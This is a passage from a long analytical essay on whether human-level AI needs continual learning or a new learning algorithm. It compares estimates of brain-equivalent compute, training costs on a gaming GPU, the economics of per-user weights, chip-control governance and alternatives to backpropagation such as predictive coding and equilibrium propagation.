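These results count against a common argument for weight updates. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, reports the view that in-context learning is enough when the pieces of an answer already exist, but that real discoveries, such as new mathematics, require a model that can update itself. If the models' weights stayed frozen while they worked, as they do in released products, then this view was wrong about mathematics, at least in that a model can find new proofs without updating its weights. The results also weaken Byrnes's March claim that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts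 when the work is sufficiently new, although a proof can be new without needing a whole new field of concepts like linear algebra.

Generalising from solved problems to unsolved ones is impressive, but this is still within mathematics, the subject that suits RLVR best. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times at little risk, a program can check the result, and the training data contains most of what mathematicians have written. A sales manager has none of these advantages, and if she loses a client, she can't keep retrying the same situation to find out what went wrong.

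The proofs also don't show that a model got better by working on them. A mathematician who spends a year on a hard problem is usually better prepared for the next one, whereas a model with frozen weights keeps only what it wrote down. To test for learning on the job, researchers could give a model a series of related open problems and let it keep its notes. They could then compare how many attempts it and a fresh copy need to solve the last problem.

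## How much computing the missing piece would take

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need only a gaming processor, while Knoche expects the missing ingredients to need more computing than leading systems use now. Each could be partly right, because a new way of learning may need computing at four stages, and the amounts can differ greatly. Researchers have to find the method, somebody has to train a capable system with it, the finished system has to run, and it may have to keep learning while it runs. AlphaZero trained on tens of millions of games, but a network that plays chess at its level probably needs fewer than 50 million parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

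| Cost | Byrnes | Knoche |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the method | Small experiments, then at most about 30 person-years from the first impressive result to superintelligence | Mostly combining and scaling up known parts |
| Training with it | About one gaming card | At least a thousand times more |
| Running the result | One gaming card | Possibly one gaming card |
| Continuing to learn | Little extra, since a brain learns and acts with the same machinery | Much more than running |

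On running costs they may not disagree at all.

### From one brain to one lifetime

Researchers measure computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated what computing speed would be enough to do any mental task a brain can, given the right software. His main method counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that arrive at synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each nerve cell fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each spike, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range probably also covers learning and the brain's slower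 chemical signals.

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Scaling up from an old estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵, but scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. These are all estimates of how much would be enough, and a cleverer design might need much less.

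To turn a speed into a training cost, Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines multiplied it by 30 years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds. Byrnes sets out her reasoning in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. At Carlsmith's central figure,

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The RTX 4090, a gaming card Nvidia released in 2022, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts current training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and the largest may be several times bigger.

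| Brain's computing speed | One 30-year lifetime | Time on one RTX 4090 at full speed | Lifetimes in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² FLOP/s | 10²¹ FLOP | 140 days | 100,000 |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 3.8 years | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 38 years | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 10²⁴ | 380 years | 100 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 3,800 years | 10 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 38,000 years | 1 |

Every tenfold change in the brain estimate changes the training time tenfold. Across Carlsmith's range, one lifetime of training therefore goes from something a patient hobbyist could do to something only a few companies, including the leading labs, could already afford. If Carlsmith is roughly right, the large labs have enough chips and are missing the software.

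Cotra gives this approach only 5% weight, and multiplies the lifetime figure by about 1,000 because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice. A computer running at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the figure already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage in energy.

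Cotra also points out that 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and that several companies could have paid that for a system that would transform the world. This is good evidence that the deep learning of the time couldn't reach human level on that budget. But as Byrnes replies, it provides little evidence about an algorithm nobody knew.

### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that human-level AI working at human speed will need something like "one consumer gaming GPU", even to train from scratch. (GPUs are graphics chips that also run most AI.) He bases this mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, an argument he set out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a system as good at science as John von Neumann, after a few years of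 work to make the algorithm efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method but prefers the lower figures for the number of synapses and how often they receive spikes. He thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty, since one proposed account of what happens inside a nerve cell amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs. His estimate is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what the card can do.

He then argues that the true requirement is far lower, because engineers would not have to copy nerve cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, and 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play the games. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get it running in real time on a 3-gigahertz machine. In the brain, thirty nerve cells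 that pass a rhythm around a loop might do the job of one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ).

Byrnes guesses that this saves a factor of 100, and says he is giving the number without justification. His claim about training depends heavily on it. For a lifetime at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the saving cuts the total to 10²¹ FLOP and the time on the card from 38 years to 140 days. That total roughly matches *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects training to take 1,000 times less computing than language models used in 2022, when large models took very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

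Byrnes's argument about memory has weakened. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, by guessing that a tenth of the cortex holds roughly what a 2022 language model knows. The 16-gigabyte card could read all of that 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card can hold, because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes could reply that most of it can stay in slower storage, since he thinks most memories are dormant at any moment. For example, a person looking at a painting may need a hint before remembering a silly drawing from school.

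He made another correction that matters more for training. A learner benefits from far more storage than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to track many possible explanations before it finds out which are right. Engineers can shrink the network afterwards, which supports the idea that running it could take little computing. Training it with little computing would be harder, because the card would have to hold the larger version.

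Byrnes's first doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, and make up for it with brute force. He also admits that he may be wrong to count stored information instead of synapses, in which case the system might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

### Why one learner wastes a graphics chip

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Knoche's essay, thinks that human-level AI plausibly needs many more parameters than a gaming card can hold, and that even if they fitted, training one to adult level on the card could take years or decades. Byrnes's own comparison of training with running also suggests that training could be slow. Raising a newborn to a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of the engineer's work. That ratio is far lower than the several hundred million extrapolated from language models, but if the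 card runs the algorithm only as fast as a human thinks, training still takes 20 years, and finishing in months would require it to run much faster.

Nesov also raises the problem of batching. A graphics chip does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it works well only if it uses each number many times. The RTX 4090 can do 83 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Suppose each weight takes up one byte and each use involves one multiplication and one addition. A lone learner then gives the chip only two operations per byte:

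10¹² bytes/s × 2 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

At that speed, Byrnes's 10²¹ FLOP would take 16 years instead of 140 days. To use the chip fully, about 40 copies have to run at the same time, sharing the same weights.

A brain-like algorithm might avoid this by using each weight many times once the chip has fetched it. Byrnes mentions that copies could also have different experiences and pool what they learn. But a single copy learning from its own experience on one card would probably leave most of the card's computing power unused.

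Cards do low-precision arithmetic faster than the figure used here, and software is improving. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a program that can train a language model of seven billion parameters on one 16-gigabyte gaming card, using 8-bit numbers and moving data in and out of the card's memory as needed. But training would still be slow. It takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a conventional run of 140 billion tokens would take 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or over two years at the RTX 4090's listed speed.

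Nesov doubts that any of this affects when human-level AI arrives, because he expects data centres that can handle quadrillion-parameter models to be common within three to five years.

### Knoche's thousandfold reply

Knoche thinks training would probably need more than 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer card. An RTX 4090 running for a year does 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so his minimum is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only two or three human lifetimes of brain computation at Carlsmith's central figure, and about a fortieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes cites as a critic, also put the number at about 1,000 graphics processors, but he based it on memory.

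Knoche expects the missing piece to take much more computing than this minimum, because replay, generated training text and imagined practice like DreamerV3's all replace experience with calculation. He accepts that agents like DreamerV3 learn from little data, but only in narrow environments, and a system that also learned language, physics, social life and tool use would have far more to model. The program might still be only a few hundred lines long.

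He is much less sure how much computing it would take to run a human-level model. Small models are cheaper to serve, so companies have strong reasons to train them for longer than is efficient. A human-level model might well fit on a gaming graphics card once somebody else had paid for the training.

### Whether saving data has to cost computing

Knoche assumes that future methods will need more computing to learn from less data, as current ones usually do. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, seems to support him. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It needs little data unless the pattern is very complicated, but it takes infinite computing. This shows that a learner can replace data with computing, but not that every saving in data requires more computing.

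A correct assumption can save both data and computing. Suppose a learner has to predict taxi fares. If it assumes a fixed charge plus a price per mile, it can work out both numbers from two rides with a little arithmetic. If it allows for any possible curve, it needs many more rides, and more computing to fit them. Convolutional networks save in a similar way by learning what an edge looks like only once, whereas the brain's visual cortex probably has to learn it separately for each part of the field of view.

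In earlier experiments, Kim and colleagues got better mathematics scores from the same text by updating the weights after smaller batches, and Aw and colleagues got more from baby videos by changing the training task. Knoche accepts that some methods reduce both data and computing, but he expects these easy reductions to run out, after which using less of one would require more of the other.

The brain is the best reason to doubt that current methods are near that point. At Carlsmith's central figure, a person reaches adulthood using about 1% of the computing in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and hears a tiny fraction of the words the model trains on. The person also learns far fewer subjects, and if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the computing advantage disappears. But if the central figure is roughly right, it is possible to learn with little computing and little data at the same time.

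So the trade looks like a property of current methods. It is a sensible default assumption for the ingredients on Knoche's list, because researchers have measured how much computing several of them take, but it tells us little about an algorithm that works differently. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Charlie O'Neill asks how far the present recipe is from the best "learner you could have on a chip", but nobody has a good way to measure that distance.

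### Whether past improvements depended on scale

The history of language models offers some evidence of how much computing better algorithms can save. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that saving came from. They say a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of eight if it matches an old method's performance with one-eighth of the FLOP.

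In experiments on small transformers, most of the common improvements tested gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older design that reads a text one token at a time), gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly duplicate one another.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the following breakdown:

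| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and data (the Chinchilla result) | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times. On this account, most of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from two changes whose benefits grew with the amount of computing used. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest network had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM trend would change the result a lot. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant twofold gain, while other studies have found gains of 7 to 20 times that grow with scale.

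Byrnes draws on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from a well-tuned transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of training instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but better data probably accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

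He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using, so a new approach would need little polishing before it became powerful. He admits that this is not strong evidence, and the same history also provides evidence against his view. To match today's largest systems, which use 10²⁶ FLOP, a new algorithm using 10²¹ FLOP would have to be about 100,000 times more efficient. The switch to transformers, the biggest change on record, improved efficiency by a factor of a few hundred. Scale alone doesn't rule out a large gain on a gaming card, though, because 10²¹ FLOP is about a thirteenth of the budget at which transformers reached that advantage.

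Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that the amount of computing used in training explains 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among leading models. Developers' own techniques mattered more for smaller models. This is a good reason to expect the biggest spender to lead as long as everyone uses similar methods. But we can't tell from the study's 809 models how a very different method would perform.

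Finding a method can take little computing even if using it well takes a lot. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* stresses that the most useful innovations work best at large scale. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1. A commenter replied that researchers first developed the paper's three largest advances at tiny scale. Both points apply to the transformer, which works best at large scale but has an eightfold advantage that is easy to notice in a small network. Gundlach and colleagues raise the harder case of a method that does worse than existing ones until it gets very large, so that only someone with a large budget would find out that it works.

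Byrnes expects researchers working with toy models to find the algorithm he thinks is missing. He argues that a long search doesn't prove the answer is complicated, since many mathematical proofs took a lot of work to find but look elegant in hindsight. But a computer can check a proof as soon as it is finished, whereas researchers have to train a system to find out whether a learning algorithm works.

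### The cost of personal weights

Batching also explains why a model that learns separately for each user would be expensive to serve. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and its chip can fetch 10¹² bytes a second. Fetching all the weights takes 0.1 seconds. If 100 users share the same weights, the chip can use each weight for all of them, so one fetch of the model produces a token for every user. If each user has different weights, the chip has to fetch 100 complete models to produce those 100 tokens, which takes 10 seconds.

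| What belongs to each user | Bytes to fetch for one token each | Tokens a second, all users together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 GB | 1,000 |
| An added 1 GB of weights | 200 GB | 500 |
| All 100 GB | 10,000 GB | 10 |

The example shows why it matters how much of the network changes. It leaves out each user's stored context and the time for arithmetic, which would be about 0.02 seconds per round on a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that Titans changes only its memory network, while Hope may change nearly all of its weights. Small adapters like the ones in CLaaS are closer to the middle row.

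To learn, a model must also work out how to change its weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. A model that learned from every token once would therefore do about three times as much arithmetic as one that only ran. Titans also has to store a running record of recent updates that is as large as the memory itself. Replay and imagined practice would multiply the work further, which is why Knoche thinks a human-level model on a gaming graphics card could act but couldn't improve itself very much.

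Companies can avoid much of this by making updates overnight and sharing them among many users. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a large firm might pay for its own version of a model, trained on its code, documents and messages, because all its employees would use the same weights. This would be a much worse deal for a freelance translator with one subscription, who would be the only user. But if Byrnes is right, every system could have a cheap card to itself, and personal weights would cost almost nothing extra.

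### What this means for controlling chips

Some proposals for governing AI rely on governments being able to track the thousands of specialised chips that large training runs need. Forethought describes a proposed international agreement that would limit any training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, which happens to equal the computation in one human lifetime at Carlsmith's central figure. A run of Knoche's minimum size would slightly exceed this limit, while a single permitted run could use 1,000 times Byrnes's 10²¹ FLOP.

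Byrnes expects that, if he is right about training, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to build superintelligence. Knowing what happens in every large data centre would then help only slightly. Regulators would have to watch researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to do this.

If Knoche is right, control over training chips remains useful, but it wouldn't give the same control over who can run the trained system. Byrnes expects the weights of a trained system to leak sooner or later, and adapting a stolen model takes far less computing than training a new one. A stolen model that needs a data centre to keep learning is easier to contain than one that can do so on a gaming card.

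A fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve. Algorithms would have to improve about a hundredfold for 10²⁴ FLOP to achieve what 10²⁶ does now. That would take just over four years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 3 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that the recent rate for catching up with an existing model is 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the time to between one and two years. A commenter on that piece objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computing for what they achieved, so later models could beat them easily.

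Forethought argues that a limit would last longer if most improvements depend on scale, because fewer of them would help models below the limit. Developers also train many of the best small models on the output of larger ones, so a limit that stopped new large models would gradually cut off that supply. A proposal called AI 2040 would do the reverse, slowing progress in algorithms while letting training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035. That looks harder, because larger runs would make a better algorithm's advantage bigger and easier to notice.

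## Whether the missing piece would look exotic

How quickly a lab can adopt a better algorithm depends partly on how similar the algorithm is to what the lab already uses. An engineer can try an extra training stage next week, but a method without gradient descent might need new software and even new chips. Knoche doubts that the missing ingredients will look "too exotic", while Byrnes expects them to include an algorithm that nobody has found. Comparing the two views requires a rough definition of "exotic".

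### Four grades of unfamiliarity

Researchers have no agreed scale for how exotic an algorithm is, so the grades below use a working scale based on how much of today's practice an engineer would have to replace.

| Grade | What is new | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A training recipe | The data, schedule or settings | Rewarding a model for useful notes; nightly self-distillation; strong weight decay; better optimisers |
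| 2. A part trained by gradient descent | A component of the network | Titans' memory; Hope's blocks; sparse memory slots |
| 3. An objective or learning loop | What the system trains to do, or where its experience comes from | Practice inside a general world model; LeCun's JEPA; built-in rewards; Dupoux and colleagues' System M |
| 4. A learning rule or representation outside gradient-trained networks | How the system learns or stores knowledge | Predictive coding; equilibrium propagation; program search |

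Self-distillation belongs in grade 1 because the network trains in the ordinary way on its own output. A world model changes where an agent practices, but the networks are conventional. Only grade 4 is exotic in the sense that it can't be described as an added part, objective or training stage.

Some candidates fall between grades. Hope adds blocks to the network but also changes when they learn, which puts it between grades 2 and 3. System M is a new learning loop, but its designers would find it by simulating evolution rather than by gradient descent. Byrnes's missing algorithm is the hardest to place. He expects an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning, which sounds like grade 3, but it would be grade 4 if its world model didn't learn by gradient descent.

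Another way to judge distance, from Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is to draw a family tree of AI methods and see how recent an ancestor language models would share with the first human-level AI. Grades 1 to 3 would branch off after modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010. Grade 4 could branch off decades earlier. Since the brain is a neural network, the essay predicts that human-level AI will use neural networks too, but that leaves open how the network learns.

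### How strange earlier ingredients looked

| Ingredient | Early version | Landmark at scale | Years between | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014, as an aid to translation | 2017, the transformer | 3 | 2 |
| Residual connections | 1997, in the memory cells of LSTMs | 2015, image networks with over 100 layers | 18 | 2 |
| Training on human feedback | 2017, in games and simulated robots | 2022, chatbots | 5 | 3 |
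| RLVR | 1992, a general rule for reinforcing successful attempts | 2024–25, reasoning models | over 30 | 3 |

The waits are rough estimates because they depend on what one counts as the core idea. But each ingredient was published well before it became important.

Attention shows how an addition to a model can become its foundation. Gundersen (2025) notes in *A History of Large Language Models* that attention was already in use before Google researchers built the transformer. Earlier translation systems used it to refer back to the original sentence, while an older kind of network did most of the processing. The transformer surprised people in 2017 by working without the older network.

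Residual connections look even plainer. Instead of passing on only its own result, f(x), a layer passes on

x + f(x)

so the original signal survives and the layer only has to learn a correction. This let engineers train much deeper networks. LSTMs had already used addition to carry information forward through time.

In the human-feedback method, people compared pairs of short clips and chose, for instance, which of two attempts by a simulated robot looked more like a backflip. A network learned to predict their choices and then supplied the reward. RLVR required even less invention, since its learning rule was decades old. The missing piece was a language model good enough to solve some of the problems by luck, so that training had successes to reinforce.

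It's harder to establish how strange these ideas looked at the time. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) offers one clue. It lists attention, working memory, stacks and queues as building blocks from psychology and computer science that people had traditionally considered incompatible with neural networks. So only a year before the transformer, some cognitive scientists saw attention as an idea from a rival tradition.

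These four examples are also a biased sample, because ideas that suit gradient descent had the best chance of succeeding in a field that uses it. Deep learning was once an outsider approach too. Transformer recounts how hand-written rules had displaced Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, by 1971. In the following years, researchers interviewed doctors and turned their expertise into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections. Those researchers would have considered a network that learned from examples grade 4.

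The field has therefore made at least one exotic switch. But the winning idea had been public for about half a century, so even a grade 4 answer may already be in an old paper. Imagined practice is also an old idea, which Lake and colleagues trace to work by Sutton in 1990, but it has yet to succeed at scale.

### Two forecasts from 2016

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "prosaic AI" to AI that would match human abilities without revealing anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building it above 10%. He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe how human-level AI might work, would have given the same group of methods a 10% to 20% chance.

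Christiano cared about this question because of safety. If human-level AI will be prosaic, researchers can work on controlling it now, using systems they already have. Less of that work would be useful if the algorithm were exotic, though he expected important similarities even then.

Developers have so far built language models by the prosaic route, and the models have progressed much further than a 10% estimate might suggest. But Christiano gave that figure only as a lower bound, and he was talking about AI that matches people's general abilities.

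Lake and colleagues made a more detailed prediction in the same year. They listed abilities that neural networks lacked and doubted that bigger datasets and more computing power would supply them.

| Missing in 2016 | What has happened since | Grade of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Aw and colleagues' predictor learned depth and simple physics from baby videos, over fractions of a second | 3 |
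| Intuitive psychology | Language models learn a lot about people's motives from text; researchers still dispute how deep this goes | 1 |
| Building new ideas from familiar parts | Leading language models solve over 90% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles | 1 and 3 |
| Causal models of the world | Dreamer 4 predicts the effects of actions in Minecraft; language models' internal maps can be badly wrong | 3 |
| Learning to learn | GPT-6 Astra picks up unfamiliar games within its context | 1 and 3 |
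| Combining planning with habit | EfficientZero V2 searches for good moves and trains a network to choose them directly, in games and simulated robots | 3 |

The first row shows how much has changed since 2016, when Lake and colleagues' example of progress was a network that judged whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. It needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn that one judgement. They did not know whether ordinary training could ever produce a general grasp of objects, and suggested that it might be infeasible to build one from scratch by gradient descent with any amount of data.

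That was too pessimistic. Deep learning has made progress on every item on the list, and a lot on some, and none of the systems in the table needed a grade 4 method. But Lake and colleagues also criticized its inefficiency. They pointed out that a person can understand the Atari game Frostbite within minutes, while the networks of the time did worse after almost a thousand hours. Training on trillions of words has produced some of the abilities on the list, but it hasn't shown how a child learns them from so little data.

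Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, still thinks the difference is fundamental. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* quotes him saying that AI starts "very dumb" and becomes smart, which is "nothing like human learning". In his view, people start out intelligent about simple things and build on that.

### What the brain suggests

Byrnes draws much of his case for something stranger from neuroscience. He cites the differences between the cortex's circuits and a transformer's layers. He also cites the brain's lack of true imitation learning, the method that trains a language model directly to output the next word a person wrote. Someone copying a tennis serve, for example, sees the racket move but never receives the other player's muscle commands.

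The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation either, at least in its textbook form. Backpropagation sends the error from the output back through the network, multiplying it by the strength of each connection it crosses. Nerve fibres carry signals mostly in one direction, so the brain would need return connections with matching strengths. *Brains and backprop* reports that this problem led Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to give up on the idea for a decade. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues at DeepMind found that random, fixed return connections can work about as well as matching ones under some conditions.

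Another objection is that most human learning has no teacher to supply an error. Hinton answers that the surrounding context can supply one. For example, a listener who hears "She scromed him with the frying pan" can guess that scromming is unpleasant.

Even if the brain uses a different learning rule from backpropagation, that rule needn't be better. Animals never evolved wheels because evolution had no workable path to a separate wheel and axle, yet wheels work well on roads. Backpropagation could likewise be a good method that evolution couldn't reach. A commenter on the essay adds that backpropagation is only one way to calculate a gradient. If the brain gets roughly the same gradient another way, its learning differs less from deep learning than its wiring does.

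One part of the brain's learning has already turned out to be familiar. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward by

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the predicted future reward and γ discounts what comes later. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells behave much as if they were signalling δ. At least here, AI researchers had the algorithm before anyone recognised it in the brain.

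### Learning without a backward pass

Predictive coding, one theory of how the cortex learns, replaces the backward pass with a process of settling. Each layer predicts the activity of the next. During training, the procedure fixes the input and the correct output, and the layers between them adjust their activity to minimise the total mismatch:

E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the activity of layer k, and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the prediction of that activity from the layer before it. Once the activity has settled, the change in each weight depends only on information available at the two units it connects.

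*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) uses a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs to illustrate why this might save data. Every weight is 1, so an input of 1 makes both outputs 1. The correct outputs are −1 and 1, so only the first needs to change. Backpropagation lowers the first output, but it also weakens the connection into the hidden unit, which both outputs depend on. In the first small step, this lowers the second output half as much as the first.

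With predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at a compromise between the input's prediction and the two correct outputs:

h = (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = 1/3

The step that follows moves the second output 40% as far as the first. If each layer also gets its own suitable learning rate, the unwanted movement disappears. The same kind of interference ruined the café network's price for a latte.

Oliviers and colleagues found that the advantage is largest in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained. The advantage in trained networks could matter for a model that keeps learning after release. But most of their theory covers networks without the nonlinear steps that real ones use, and their experiments were small.

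The advantage may not require predictive coding. Perfectly avoiding interference is equivalent to following the natural gradient, a known method that corrects backpropagation's step for the way weights affect one another. The full correction takes a lot of computation in a large network. If somebody found an approximation that took much less, language models could gain a benefit discovered through grade 4 research by using a grade 1 optimiser.

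Equilibrium propagation is a related method with a different purpose. The network settles once, then settles again while a small force of strength β pulls its output toward the correct answer. The difference between the two states gives the direction in which to change the weights, θ:

gradient ≈ (1/β) × [∂E/∂θ with the pull − ∂E/∂θ without it]

As β shrinks toward zero, this becomes the gradient of the error, which backpropagation also calculates. Equilibrium propagation is therefore a new way to do gradient descent, and we have no reason to expect it to need fewer examples. It is attractive because an analogue chip could do the settling physically, using little energy.

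Both methods have recently moved beyond toy problems. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined them in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* to train a ten-layer network on 1.28 million photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation and 15.3% for AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012. In *PotentialEP*, Gower (2026) trained an image generator that scored 3.64 for image quality, compared with 3.54 for backpropagation (lower is better). But the network had to settle three times for each training example, once freely and once with a push in each direction.

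Settling makes these methods slow on standard hardware. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling rounds equals the number of layers, which lets the correction travel all the way back. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025) explains that these rounds must run in sequence, whereas graphics chips are good at doing many things at once. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that predictive coding falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper, partly because the software doesn't update the layers in parallel. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that researchers can now train networks of more than 100 layers with predictive coding, but only on simple tasks.

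*Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) attributes backpropagation's dominance to a "hardware lottery", in which algorithms succeed because they fit the available chips. If so, a better learning rule could exist and still look bad in every benchmark, so there is reason to be wary of judging biological rules by their speed on today's machines. This argument does little to support Byrnes, though, because he expects the missing algorithm to run on a gaming graphics card.

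### Better optimisers

An optimiser turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Adam, the standard choice for about a decade, tracks the recent size and direction of each weight's gradient and gives every weight its own step size. AdamW is Adam with a better form of weight decay. Muon treats the weights between two layers as one matrix and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

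Muon is an improvement in some settings. According to the PyTorch project, Chinese developers used Muon or a variant to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a lower loss than AdamW on a 72-billion-parameter model, while processing twice as much text between updates.

The gains from competing optimisers are small compared with the gap between people and machines. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned the optimisers carefully and found that the fastest ones trained a 100-million-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast.

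Later comparisons are mixed. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. When the two were compared by training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half the time. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning. Larger models needed less data, relative to their size, for AdamW to overtake Muon.

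Knoche thinks researchers have searched thoroughly for better optimisers, since for years every other thesis seemed to propose one that beat Adam on some narrow test. A much better one could still turn up, but two decades of improvements at Muon's rate would not explain a thousandfold difference in data.

### Rewards that evolution supplied

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, argues that the brain's advantage lies in its reward functions, not its architecture (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). Evolution may have given people many specialised signals about what to attend to and what to want. Newborns, for instance, prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face.

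Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Byrnes's version of this picture. One part of the brain learns during life, much as an artificial network does. A second part is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that guide the first. An AI built this way would be grade 3, because gradient descent could still do the learning.

The best evidence that extra rewards help comes from curiosity. DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, learned from a mixture of two rewards:

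total reward = game reward + β × novelty

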